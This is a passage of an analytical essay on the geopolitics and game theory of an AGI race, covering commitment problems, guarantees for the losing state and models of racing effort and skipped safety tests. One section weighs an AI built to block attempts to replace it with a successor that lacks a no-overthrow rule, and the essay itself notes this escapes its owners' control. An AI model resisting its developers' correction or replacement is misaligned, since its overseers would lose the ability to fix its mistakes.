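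Better tools could give both men more fish and better paths, but not more authority over each other.

This explains why abundance doesn't end competition for control, but it doesn't show that the two men have to compete. Their gains and losses of authority must add up to zero even when neither man rules the other, or when Robinson decides where to fish and Friday decides when to light the fire. Pagano thinks this kind of equality spoils the meaning of power. That is a loss to someone who wants to rule, like the students who paid to set a stranger's pay, but not to someone who only fears being ruled.

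Pagano calls national security a public good within a country, since protecting one citizen protects the others, but notes that it can be positional between rivals. Whether it is depends largely on how a country makes itself safer. Satellites that track a rival's submarines reduce the rival's security, whereas fixing the software in one's own power grid does not make anyone else less safe. Two rivals that fear each other could both gain from a deal that favoured such repairs over tracking submarines.

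If Friday would give up 50 fish a month to be free, and Robinson values his authority at 20 fish, both would gain from any price in between. But Robinson could take the fish and go on giving orders. A country that lost the race to AGI might hope to buy its freedom from the winner, but it would run the same risk.

### Dividing what seems indivisible

Some disputes, such as who will sit on a throne, appear to have no middle ground. Long before he wrote about AGI, Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* whether such disputes could explain why states fight. Fighting is expensive, so there should usually be a deal that both sides prefer. In his example, two states want the same $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. If they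 couldn't split the prize, there might be no such deal.

Fearon doubts that many disputes are over things that cannot be divided, because states can pay each other, trade concessions on other matters, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Even in the quarrel over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian War, the two candidates could in principle have reigned in alternate years, but custom and domestic politics made that unthinkable.

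*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that a war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, and a highly destructive one. Suppose the prize is worth 100, one state has a 60% chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 48 to that state and 32 to its rival. Drawing lots at the same odds would be worth 60 and 40, so both should prefer it. They don't draw lots because the loser could refuse to accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

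The United States and China could, in theory, draw lots for the right to build the first superintelligence. But the loser would still have its data centres, engineers and missiles, and it would have to stand by while its rival became able to rule it. Taking turns would work even less well, because whoever went first could prevent the second turn. Side payments are also difficult, because the future winner won't have the money to make them until it has won, and by then nobody can force it to pay.

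Votes can divide control, but a member's power isn't proportional to its votes in the way that a dividend is proportional to shares. In a joint AI project whose three members have 45, 45 and 10 votes, any two members make a majority, so the member with 10 has as much power as either of the others. If the votes are 51, 39 and 10 instead, the largest member decides everything alone, whereas the same six-point increase in its shares would have raised its part of the dividend by only six percentage points.

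Indivisibility is therefore a weak argument by itself. People can divide control, if clumsily, and the harder problem is to make the division last.

### Why a winner can stop paying

Suppose the winner of the race promises the loser $100 billion a year. At first, if the money stopped, the loser could cost the winner $150 billion a year, perhaps by withholding minerals or disrupting its trade. A winner that cares only about its own interests will pay. A few years later, its AI has found substitutes for the minerals, and the loser can do only $60 billion of damage a year. The loser then can't stop the winner from cutting the payment to $60 billion, or from ending it once the loser can do no damage at all.

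In general, a promise to pay *d* a year is credible only while breaking it would cost the winner at least *d* a year. If the loser can't penalize the winner for breaking it, a promise of $10 trillion is worth as little as a promise of $100 billion. A decisive strategic advantage puts the loser in roughly this position, so a winner that gains control over its rivals can also stop sharing its money with them.

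Profit-sharing schemes rely on courts or treaties, which a dominant state could ignore. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a mathematical model of the AGI race with a "suicide region", where players rush to deploy AGI although they expect to end up worse off. In the model, sharing a large enough percentage of the prize through windfall clauses eliminates this region. But this works only if competitors believe the winner will hand over the share.

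In business, people often keep promises because they want to deal with each other again. Fearon explains why this may fail between states by imagining two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Neither can trust the other, no matter how often they expect to meet, because a dead man can't retaliate. Similarly, a country that has permanently lost its power can't punish a rival for breaking a promise.

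Bad publicity is unlikely to deter a state from breaking its promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish a state that breaks its word by treating it worse later, but they can do that only if they still have something it needs. An aggressive government could also behave well until it had won, since the eventual gain would be worth the wait.

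The winner might pay voluntarily. Patell and Guest warn that a financial penalty that looks large today may look trivial after an AI boom, but so may a fixed payment. At $100 billion a year, it would be 2% of a $5 trillion government budget, but 0.002% of a budget a thousand times as large. If the payment were that small a share of its budget, the winner might keep paying just because it slightly disliked breaking promises.

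This is probably the best reply to the commitment problem, but it protects the loser's income better than its independence, since the loser would rely on the winner for that income. The winner's intentions might also change, because elections and coups replace leaders and power can alter the ones who stay. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. Even a winner with no desire to rule might have a reason to act against the loser. Delaney suggests that a dominant United States might weaken China's government in advance so that it could not become a threat after catching up. China could promise to remain peaceful, but that promise would be as hard to make believable as the United States' own.

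### Why the expected loser may not wait

A country that foresees this has a reason to act while it still can. Fearon argues that a declining state may start a war even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. German leaders in 1914 were willing to risk war partly because Russia's army was growing. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for being left alone, but a stronger Russia would have had no reason to keep the promise.

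Powell works out the most that a rising state can credibly offer. As an invented example, suppose two countries have 100 a year to divide and value a payment next year at 90% of the same payment now. All the income from this year onward is then worth 1,000 to them. They are evenly matched today, and a war would destroy a fifth of the total, so each would expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 400 from fighting. An equal split would give each 500.

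But one of them will gain a decisive advantage next year. It could then seize everything and lose only 5%, so it would never settle for less than 950 out of 1,000. That leaves at most 50 for its rival, which is worth 45 today. Even if it also hands over all of this year's 100, its offer is worth only 145. The rival does better by fighting now, which is worth 400, although both countries would prefer the equal split to war.

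A smaller shift leaves room for a deal. Suppose the rising country's chance of winning a war will only increase from 50% to 75%, and war stays as destructive as before. It will then be able to secure 600 by force, so it can credibly promise its rival the other 400, which is worth 360 today. With this year's 100, the rival gets 460, which is more than it would get by fighting. Powell concludes that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by a large amount very quickly, as people who expect an intelligence explosion predict it will.

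He finds the same mechanism in work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson on coups and transitions to democracy. A rich elite that fears a revolution can promise to share its money, but the poor expect the sharing to stop once the danger has passed. Giving them the vote is more convincing, because they can use it to claim a share later.

*The Political Coase Theorem* describes an experiment that gives this some support. The theorem holds that, without transaction costs, people should agree on efficient policies whoever has power. In the laboratory, players achieved better overall results when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when using them required redistributing political power. But the players could rely on the experimenter to enforce the rules, and a country that dominated the world would have nobody above it to do the same.

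### A joint project with vetoes

To reassure a likely loser, the leader has to either give it some power that is hard to take back or make itself unable to do the harm the loser fears. Patell and Guest call measures of the second kind "foreclosure guarantees". For either kind, it matters who would enforce the measure after somebody had won and whether it would have to be in place before anyone took the lead.

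Rivals could build superintelligence together. Katzke and Futerman note that some people have proposed a single international project. If every member had a veto, none could use the shared AI to rule another, but the veto would offer little protection if one member held all the machines. If the data centres were in Texas, for example, American soldiers could quickly seize them and override a Chinese veto.

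The members could instead spread the data centres across several countries and divide the digital keys needed to run the model, so that any member could enforce its veto by withdrawing, which would stop the model. This might work quite well until somebody copied the whole model, or used it to design a smaller one that could run at home. Once the members' hospitals and factories depended on the model, any member could also extort the rest by threatening to withdraw.

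The project would have to begin before anyone had a clear lead, because a country with its own superintelligence would have little reason to exchange it for a vote.

### Computing power instead of cash

The leader could also give its rival some of the resources that make the leader strong. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to do this to avoid being attacked. He also notes that European powers had a custom of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make gains of their own. Chips might serve the same purpose today. Unlike cash, chips in the follower's own data centres would add to the harm the follower could do if the leader broke the deal, so nobody else would have to enforce it.

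The leader would have to deliver the chips while they could still make a difference. The United States has nine times China's computing power, so it would have to hand over four-ninths of its own to make the two equal. Chips also wear out and become outdated within a few years, so the follower would need replacements. Unless it could make them itself, it would again depend on a promise.

The leader also has reason to worry, because the follower might use the chips to overtake it. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon thinks states can avoid such wars if they can trade sources of power in pieces small enough that no single transfer changes the balance much. Powell gives a contrasting example, a mountain pass, where a small piece of land brings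 a large military advantage. If a certain amount of computing power were enough to start an intelligence explosion, the last shipment of chips needed to reach that amount would likewise bring a large advantage.

### Deterrents that the loser keeps

A country that can still devastate the winner can enforce the settlement itself instead of relying on the winner's goodwill, but it has to make its weapons survivable before the leader gains the ability to destroy them. There is a precedent for rivals helping each other with this. Katzke and Futerman cite a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave priority to nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. A leader in AI could similarly agree not to build the sensors and interceptors that would make its rival's missiles useless.

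Nuclear weapons can protect a government's survival, but they are a poor way to enforce payment of a dividend, because nobody would believe a threat to destroy a city over a late payment. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, wants countries to be able to retaliate "across a wide range of tools". A state that could also disrupt the winner's trade or computer networks could credibly threaten to retaliate for smaller breaches.

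Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps, with some fields far ahead of others. If he is right, the loser would keep some bargaining power for a long time. A country with the best models might still need another's factories, and each could punish the other for breaking a deal. This undermines the assumption that the loser can do no damage, though the conclusion would still follow if that assumption were true.

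MAIM's threats of sabotage can deter a rival only before one country pulls ahead. Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that whichever finished first could stop the other from attacking. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a threatened country would also have to know how far its rival had got, which is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge.

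### Limits that inspectors can check

Rivals could also agree that nobody will build anything capable of dominating the rest. If the agreement holds, there will be no winner whom the others have to trust. Inspectors can report a violation, but the other parties have to stop it by restarting their own projects, imposing sanctions or attacking the violator's data centres.

The other members of the agreement need enough time to detect a violation and respond. If inspectors would take three months to notice a secret project and the other members six months to respond, the agreement is safe only if a violator needs more than nine months to reach a decisive advantage. Better algorithms would gradually shorten the time a violator needs.

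Verification may also create a danger. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification slows the race while AGI is in development but makes the "breakout" stage less stable.

Of all these devices, verified limits probably require the least from a future winner, but each government has to make a large concession today by giving up its own chance of winning.

### An AI that refuses to overthrow governments

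Delaney suggests a way to bind the winner that would not depend on the loser's strength. The United States could write into its model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave, that the AI must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any attempt to build a new AI without this rule. The AI would then enforce the promise after the win. Patell and Guest discuss the same approach, which they describe as writing sovereignty into model specs.

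Developers would have to build the rule in before the AI became powerful enough to matter, and China would need a way to check that they had. Publishing the document would not be enough, since the United States might secretly train a second model without the rule. If Chinese experts examined the model itself, they might be able to steal it. The guarantee would also have to cover every American company. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw even the work of Google DeepMind, a private firm, as an extension of American state power.

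The rule against successors would make the promise last, but it is also the most dangerous part. An AI that resists its owners' attempts to replace it has escaped their control in one important respect. If its developers had made a mistake, perhaps by defining "overthrow" so broadly that the AI refused to help against an invasion, they might be unable to correct it. If they defined the word too narrowly, the AI could help to bankrupt a foreign government or manipulate an election without breaking the promise.

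Delaney thinks the United States may be reluctant to commit itself to this extent. He also finds it hard to imagine anything else it could do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive advantage. Researchers can't yet make an AI's values reliable or easy for outsiders to check. If they could do both, this would be the most promising of the devices, because it would still work if the loser had no power left.

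### Agreeing before anyone is ahead

Nearly all of these devices have to be in place before either side gains a lead. The two sides are also most likely to agree then, because neither knows which of them will need the protection. As one pulls ahead, it has less reason to accept limits, and the other becomes less able to insist on them. The deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer China would therefore come when an American promise would be hardest to believe.

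An imperfect promise can still be useful. Patell and Guest point out that China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy China's independence. A modest reassurance might then be enough to keep China from starting a war. China may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would only have to last until then.

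Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it against them. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%. If American promises and safeguards cut the chance of use to 20%, the risk falls to 5%. But if an intelligence explosion then began in American data centres, the first two probabilities might rise to 90% each. Even with the promises and safeguards, the risk would be about 16%, more than the original 10%.

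## How a prize of control changes effort and caution in a race

Rivals that can't agree in advance on who, if anyone, will be in charge have to decide how hard to compete and how much danger to accept. A simple model of a contest between two equal rivals shows how those decisions change when the winner may gain control as well as money. The model's numbers are invented, so they illustrate the incentives but don't predict their strength.

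### Effort in a race for money and control

Each rival puts in effort, which includes chips and researchers' time, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A rival that puts in 30 units of effort against a single opponent's 10 wins three times out of four.

AGI brings in money worth M. The loser gets a share s of it and the winner keeps the rest. With probability q, the winner's lead also brings dominance, which is worth C to the winner and costs the loser L. On average:

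- The winner gets (1 − s)M + qC.
- The loser gets sM − qL.
- The prize spread is (1 − 2s)M + q(C + L).

Suppose one rival spends x units of effort and the other spends y. One more unit raises the first rival's chance of winning by about y/(x + y)², and is worth spending only if this increase, multiplied by the spread, is greater than 1. When both spend the same amount, y/(x + y)² is 1/(4x), so each rival stops adding effort at a quarter of the spread. Only the sum of C and L affects the spread, so the fear of being ruled raises effort as much as an equally strong wish to rule.

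Let M be 100, C be 30 and L be 50.

| Chance of dominance (q) | Loser's share of the money (s) | Prize spread | Effort of each rival | Each rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 108 | 27 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 1/2 | 8 | 2 | 47 |
| 1 | 0 | 180 | 45 | −5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 80 | 20 | 20 |

Sharing the money equally cuts each rival's effort by 25, whatever the chance of dominance, but it ends the race only if dominance is impossible. When dominance is certain, each rival's effort is still 20, nearly as much as in a winner-take-all race for money alone. If rivals think dominance is only 10% likely, each one's effort is 2. Beliefs about whether a lead would last and could force rivals to submit therefore strongly affect how hard they race.

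Money could in principle make up for the loss of control. If dominance were certain, giving the loser 90% of the money would end the race. The winner would have 10 in money plus control worth 30, and the loser would have 90 in money minus a loss of 50, leaving each with 40. This assumes that the winner keeps its promise to pay, which a dominant winner might not do. If M were 1,000, the loser would need only 54% of the money for the two to end up equal. But if the winner kept all 1,000, the spread would be 1,080 and each rival would spend 270. Abundance therefore makes it easier to compensate the loser, but makes the race much fiercer if the winner doesn't share.

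When dominance is certain and the winner takes all the money, each rival expects to end up 5 worse off than if AGI had never been possible. Dropping out would be worse still, because the rival would then lose for certain and get −50. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar result for companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the example here, two rivals are enough, because the loser suffers whether or not it took part.

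### Paying to keep control away from a rival

Economists had studied prizes that harm the loser before anyone applied the idea to AGI. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil. The United States and Russia had no use for them but feared that another country would buy them. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out how much a seller in Ukraine's position could charge.

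A buyer will pay up to the object's value to it plus the harm it would suffer if the rival it fears most got the object instead. In the example above, the most a buyer would pay for control is 30 + 50 = 80, the same sum that enters the prize spread.

The seller can also get money from parties that receive nothing, by threatening to give the object to the most feared rival of any party that refuses to take part. If two potential buyers would each pay up to 50 to prevent that, the seller can collect 100 by keeping the object, more than the 80 it would get by selling it. In general, the seller does better not to sell when the harm to everyone else is greater than the value to any buyer. Jehiel and colleagues think Ukraine did something similar when it agreed to give up its nuclear weapons. In 1994 it got $350 million in American economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling them,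 and Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of its debts.

Nobody owns AGI in this way. Two rivals can each build it, so paying one to stop doesn't keep it from the other. The seller in the model can also commit not to sell later, as Ukraine did by destroying missiles, whereas a lab that pauses still has its chips and researchers and could resume. But rivals would still benefit if nobody could gain control. If they already share the money equally and are certain that one of them will dominate, a reliable agreement that nobody will dominate would raise each one's expected payoff from 20 to 50, so each should be willing to give up as much as 30 for it.

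### When the greater effort always wins

Luck matters a great deal in the model so far, since a rival that spends twice as much as the other still loses one time in three. In what economists call an all-pay auction, the rival that spends more always wins, and the loser does not get back what it spent.

Neither rival can then settle on a fixed effort, because the other could win with slightly more. Each instead chooses at random, with every amount from zero up to the full spread equally likely. If the spread is 180, an effort of 60 wins a third of the time, so its expected gain is 60, equal to the effort. The same is true of any other amount up to 180, so neither rival can do better by choosing differently.

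Average effort is half the spread, twice as much as before. With dominance certain, each rival spends 90 on average if the winner keeps all the money and 40 if they share it equally. In the winner-take-all case, this spending cancels out the whole expected gain from competing, so each rival can expect only −50, the same as if it had surrendered at the start.

A real race would probably fall between these two contests. It would be closer to an all-pay auction if an intelligence explosion turned small leads into huge ones, and closer to a lottery if success depended on unpredictable breakthroughs. Gan represents this with a single number, the contest's sensitivity to arriving early. In the main version of the model, a lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the commercial prize, and labs put half of their compute into making AI more capable. That share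 falls to about 8% if the sensitivity is halved and rises to 95%, the most the model allows, if it is doubled.

### Cutting corners on safety

Suppose a rival can also skip some safety tests. Doing so raises its chance of winning by five percentage points, but adds one percentage point to the risk of a disaster in which each rival loses 600. Its expected loss is 1% of 600, or 6, and its expected gain is 5% of the prize spread.

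If dominance is certain and the winner keeps all the money, the gain from skipping the tests is 5% of 180, or 9, so the rival skips them. If the rivals share the money equally, the gain falls to 5% of 80, or 4, and the rival keeps the tests. In this example, sharing the money stops the rivals from taking this risk, though it doesn't end the race.

The rivals skip the tests only when the spread between the winner's and loser's payoffs is above 120. Without any sharing of the money, they skip the tests if they think dominance is more than 25% likely. If dominance is certain, giving the loser 30% of the money lowers the spread to 120, which is enough to keep them from skipping the tests. But if the harm from losing control were 100 instead of 50, the spread would be 130 even with equal sharing, and they would skip the tests.

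If both rivals skip the tests, neither becomes more likely to win, and the risk of disaster rises by 2%, which leaves each of them 12 worse off. Yet in the winner-take-all race, neither wants to restore its tests alone, because it would avoid a loss of 6 but give up 9. This is partly because each rival ignores the loss of 6 that its own recklessness imposes on the other. A penalty of 6 would raise a rival's loss from skipping the tests to 12, which is more than the 9 it gains, so both would keep them.

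*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the source of the "suicide region", has a bleaker result: the size of the disaster makes no difference to when states deploy AGI. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the state that deploys first pays a cost I and receives all of AGI's value except the share s that goes to the other state. The AGI is safe with probability p. If it isn't, both states suffer equally, whichever of them deployed it, so the disaster cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Each state wants to deploy first once AGI's value exceeds

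I / ((1 − 2s) × p).

If I = 10 and p = 80%, this threshold is 12.5 when the leader keeps everything and 62.5 when the follower gets 40%. With equal sharing, no value is high enough, so the rush to deploy first ends.

Both results depend heavily on the assumptions. The disaster cancels out because a state that waits expects its rival to deploy an equally dangerous AGI. In the safety-test example, a rival can make disaster less likely by being careful, so the size of the disaster does affect its choice. Equal sharing ends the rush because the entire prize can be divided. If a safe AGI also guaranteed dominance, with C + L at 80 as before, the leader would gain another 0.8 × 80 = 64 from being first. That is far more than the cost of 10, so both states would rush to deploy even if they shared all the money equally.

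Concern about safety can make a race worse. Suppose a state believes that its rival's AGI is five percentage points more likely than its own to cause a disaster in which it would lose 600. It then has an extra 30 to gain by building AGI first. If each state thinks it is the more careful one, both have this extra reason to hurry.

### Enmity between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential early model in which safety is a matter of degree. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

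A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how able anyone is, including itself. Lowering safety by a small amount, d, raises a team's chance of winning by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the level of safety. The extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so it costs d/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

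safety = μ / (e × n),

with a maximum of 1. For two teams with μ = 1, full enmity means a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely. With five teams, the same halved enmity still leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

Enmity in this sense is the prize spread divided by the difference in value between winning and disaster. If disaster is worth −600 and dominance is certain, the two rivals in the main example have an enmity of about 0.25 when the winner keeps all the money. Sharing the money equally lowers it to about 0.12, and this remaining enmity comes from control.

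Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. The omission is significant for a race over dominance, because this is the attitude behind the slogan "Better dead than Red", and people who hold it may see little reason to be careful.

In the model, information about the teams' abilities can make disaster more likely. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero when nobody knows anyone's ability, about 42% when everyone's ability is public, and 56% when each team knows only its own. A team that knows it is weak, or that a competitor is close behind, has more reason to gamble. Mistaken beliefs can also be dangerous. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites work in which a competitor that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability, and other work in which a competitor that learns it is far behind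 gives up. Inspections could avoid some of this danger by checking that a rival has kept to agreed limits without revealing how good its researchers are.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Safety testing makes a race somewhat less dangerous, but states could also stop racing altogether. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a selfish state would choose to stop. In their model, two states each decide whether to race, which carries a 15% risk of disaster if they win, or to pause and make sure their AI is safe. A state that pauses is less likely to beat one that races. A safe victory is worth 1, and the loser gets between 0 and 1, depending on the size of the winner's advantage.

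The decision depends mainly on how bad a disaster would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, and a winner that takes everything, their formulas give three outcomes:

- If a disaster is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state wants to pause if it expects the other to, and to race if it doesn't.
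- Above about 8.9 times, each state pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser gets 0.3 instead of nothing, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, which makes a pause easier to sustain. Roussel and colleagues never let the loser's payoff fall below zero, so they leave out the case where a country ends up worse off than before because it has to obey the winner. A payoff of −0.5 in the same formulas raises the thresholds to about 2.9 and 13.8.

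*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, seems to contradict this, because in its model the harm to the loser has no effect on whether a pause can hold. The results differ because "pause" means something different in each model. In the model from Roussel and colleagues, states that pause are still competing, and one of them eventually wins safely. In the LessWrong post, a pause means that nobody builds superintelligence, so a state that breaks it alone is certain to win and only has to weigh victory against disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, both sides can have good reason to keep the pause once the risk of disaster is above 10%, however bad defeat would be.

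Even then, the worse defeat would be, the more the two sides need to trust each other. Suppose victory is worth 1, disaster is worth −19 and the risk of disaster is 10%. If defeat is worth −1, a state should keep the pause when it thinks its rival is at least 47% likely to do the same. If defeat is worth −3, that threshold rises to 64%. A country that fears foreign rule will therefore want better inspections than one that fears only lost profits, even if both would honour an agreement they trusted.

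Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern about losing control of AI has grown. They cite open letters, polls, summits and the creation of government safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence that more people take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show much about whether leaders are more willing to pause, because that depends on how they rank the danger against losing the race, and a president could become twice as worried about both.

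### How much speed comes from the prize

Racing labs go too fast both because they want the prize and because each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. Gan tries to separate these two causes for three labs going through a period of very rapid progress. In the main scenario, the labs take 18 months to get through this period and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that served the labs' joint interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

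If the prize no longer depended on speed, but each lab still ignored the danger to the others, the period would last 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. That closes about 91% of the gap. If each lab instead counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance would be 33%, which leaves only about 39% of the gap due to the prize. The average of these two estimates of the prize's share is about 65%.

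The 65% depends on Gan's assumptions and does not measure the real AI industry. Gan chose the contest's sensitivity so that racing labs would put half their compute into capability research, and that choice accounts for much of the prize's apparent importance. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. Gan's prize is also purely commercial. A prize of control over rivals would give labs or states more reason to hurry, because the loser would be harmed as well as missing out.

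In the same model, safety rules work less well if they leave the prize unchanged. Making every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The risk would fall further if the labs didn't respond by moving more compute from customers to capability research. Gan makes this objection to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

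### Unequal rivals and races over time

In the main model, the two rivals are equally strong and hold the same beliefs, which is rare among real rivals. Suppose they share the money equally, but one is certain that a lead would bring dominance and the other thinks it only 10% likely. Their spreads are then 80 and 8. The convinced rival spends about 6.6, the doubter spends about 0.7, and the convinced rival wins 91% of the time. If the convinced rival persuades the doubter that a lead is certain to bring dominance, both will spend 20. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could draw China into one in this way.

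Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, find a similar pattern in contests for political favours, where contenders who value the prize less tend to stay out and total spending is low. With more than two countries, some may stay out even though they have a lot to lose. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic nonparticipation*, show that staying out can be a party's best strategy although it doesn't protect them from harm. A middle-sized country might reasonably decline to join an AGI race and still end up under the winner's control.

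Being behind may affect caution differently from effort. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing were more likely to choose fast but unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar case between states, in which the leader can pause but the follower races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A laboratory game can't reproduce a government's fear of losing its independence, but that fear would probably make the risk more tempting.

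The main model also gives each side only one decision, but real competitors can watch each other and stop along the way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and Amodei agreed that this would be better. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study why two companies with such preferences might still fail to stop. In their model, each company advances until it stops for good, and further progress raises both its profits and the risk of disaster.

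If each company can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the risk of the next step outweighs the extra profit from taking it while the other stands still. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both may keep racing until disaster strikes. Faster detection usually helps, but it can also tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first.

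Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company that stops slightly behind its rival still makes a profit. A country that expected to lose its independence by stopping in second place would presumably wait longer for proof that its rival had stopped.

Effort in the main model is pure waste, but real AI research also produces medicines and software that people want. If useful products recovered half the cost of each unit of effort, each rival would double its effort, from 45 to 90 in the winner-take-all race with certain dominance. The extra research would benefit customers but also bring dangerous systems closer.

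The model also treats q, the chance of dominance, as fixed, although racing could change it. If heavy spending sped up AI research enough to raise q from 0.1 to 0.5, rivals that shared the money equally would increase their effort from 2 to 10, which might raise q further. Racing could therefore give two countries good reason to fear dominance, even if they had little fear of it at first.
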